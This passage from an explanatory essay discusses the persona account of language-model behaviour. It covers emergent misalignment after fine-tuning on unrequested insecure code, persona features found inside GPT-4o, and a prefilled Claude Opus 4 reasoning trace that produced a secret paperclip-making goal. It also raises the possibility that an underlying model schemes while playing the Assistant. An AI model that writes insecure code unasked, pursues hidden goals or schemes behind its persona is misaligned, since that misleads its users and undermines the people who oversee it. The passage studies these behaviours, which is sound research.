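To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a competent and honest programmer writes insecure code unasked 1% of the time, a careless one 20% of the time and a malicious one 50% of the time. Starting from a strong expectation of competence, the probabilities change as follows:

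| Insecure answers seen | Competent and honest | Careless | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 28% | 56% | 16% |
| 5 | under 0.1% | 8% | 92% |

If the user had asked for insecure code, all three characters might write it equally often, and the probabilities would not change. This matches experimental results. Fine-tuning on unrequested insecure code causes emergent misalignment, but two groups of researchers found that the same code does not cause it when the training prompts explicitly request insecure code. An explanation based only on the simplicity of the trained behaviour would have to account for the large effect of adding that request.

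Measurements inside models provide further support. A study of OpenAI's GPT-4o found an internal feature that strongly controls emergent misalignment and also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Other researchers found a direction in a model's activity that separates the Assistant from other characters and that existed before the model was trained as an assistant.

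However, fine-tuning can't be literal Bayesian updating on characters like these. Under the table's assumptions, thousands of examples would make it almost certain that the Assistant was malicious, yet the models fine-tuned on bad advice gave misaligned answers to only a minority of unrelated questions. Marks and colleagues also attribute some strange mistakes, such as the claim that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, to the model imitating its character badly. This may well be right, but if any unhumanlike behaviour can count as bad imitation, few observations could refute the account.

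The persona model leads to a different forecast about goals from the one about hydrogen. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour to come from familiar traits, such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, or from the way fiction portrays AI. When they began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about not revealing its secret goal, the model continued with a plan to make paperclips, a stock example in writing about AI takeover. The opening words supplied the secrecy, so this isn't evidence that the model was scheming. But it suggests that a model prompted to have a goal draws one from writing about AI, since Claude's training as an assistant probably didn't reward making paperclips.

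Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an AI's behaviour is explained by the Assistant, the character it plays. At one extreme, the underlying model simulates the character and has no aims of its own. At the other, it has its own aims and plays the Assistant because doing so serves them. The second possibility would be scheming by the underlying model, and evidence about the character's traits can't rule it out.
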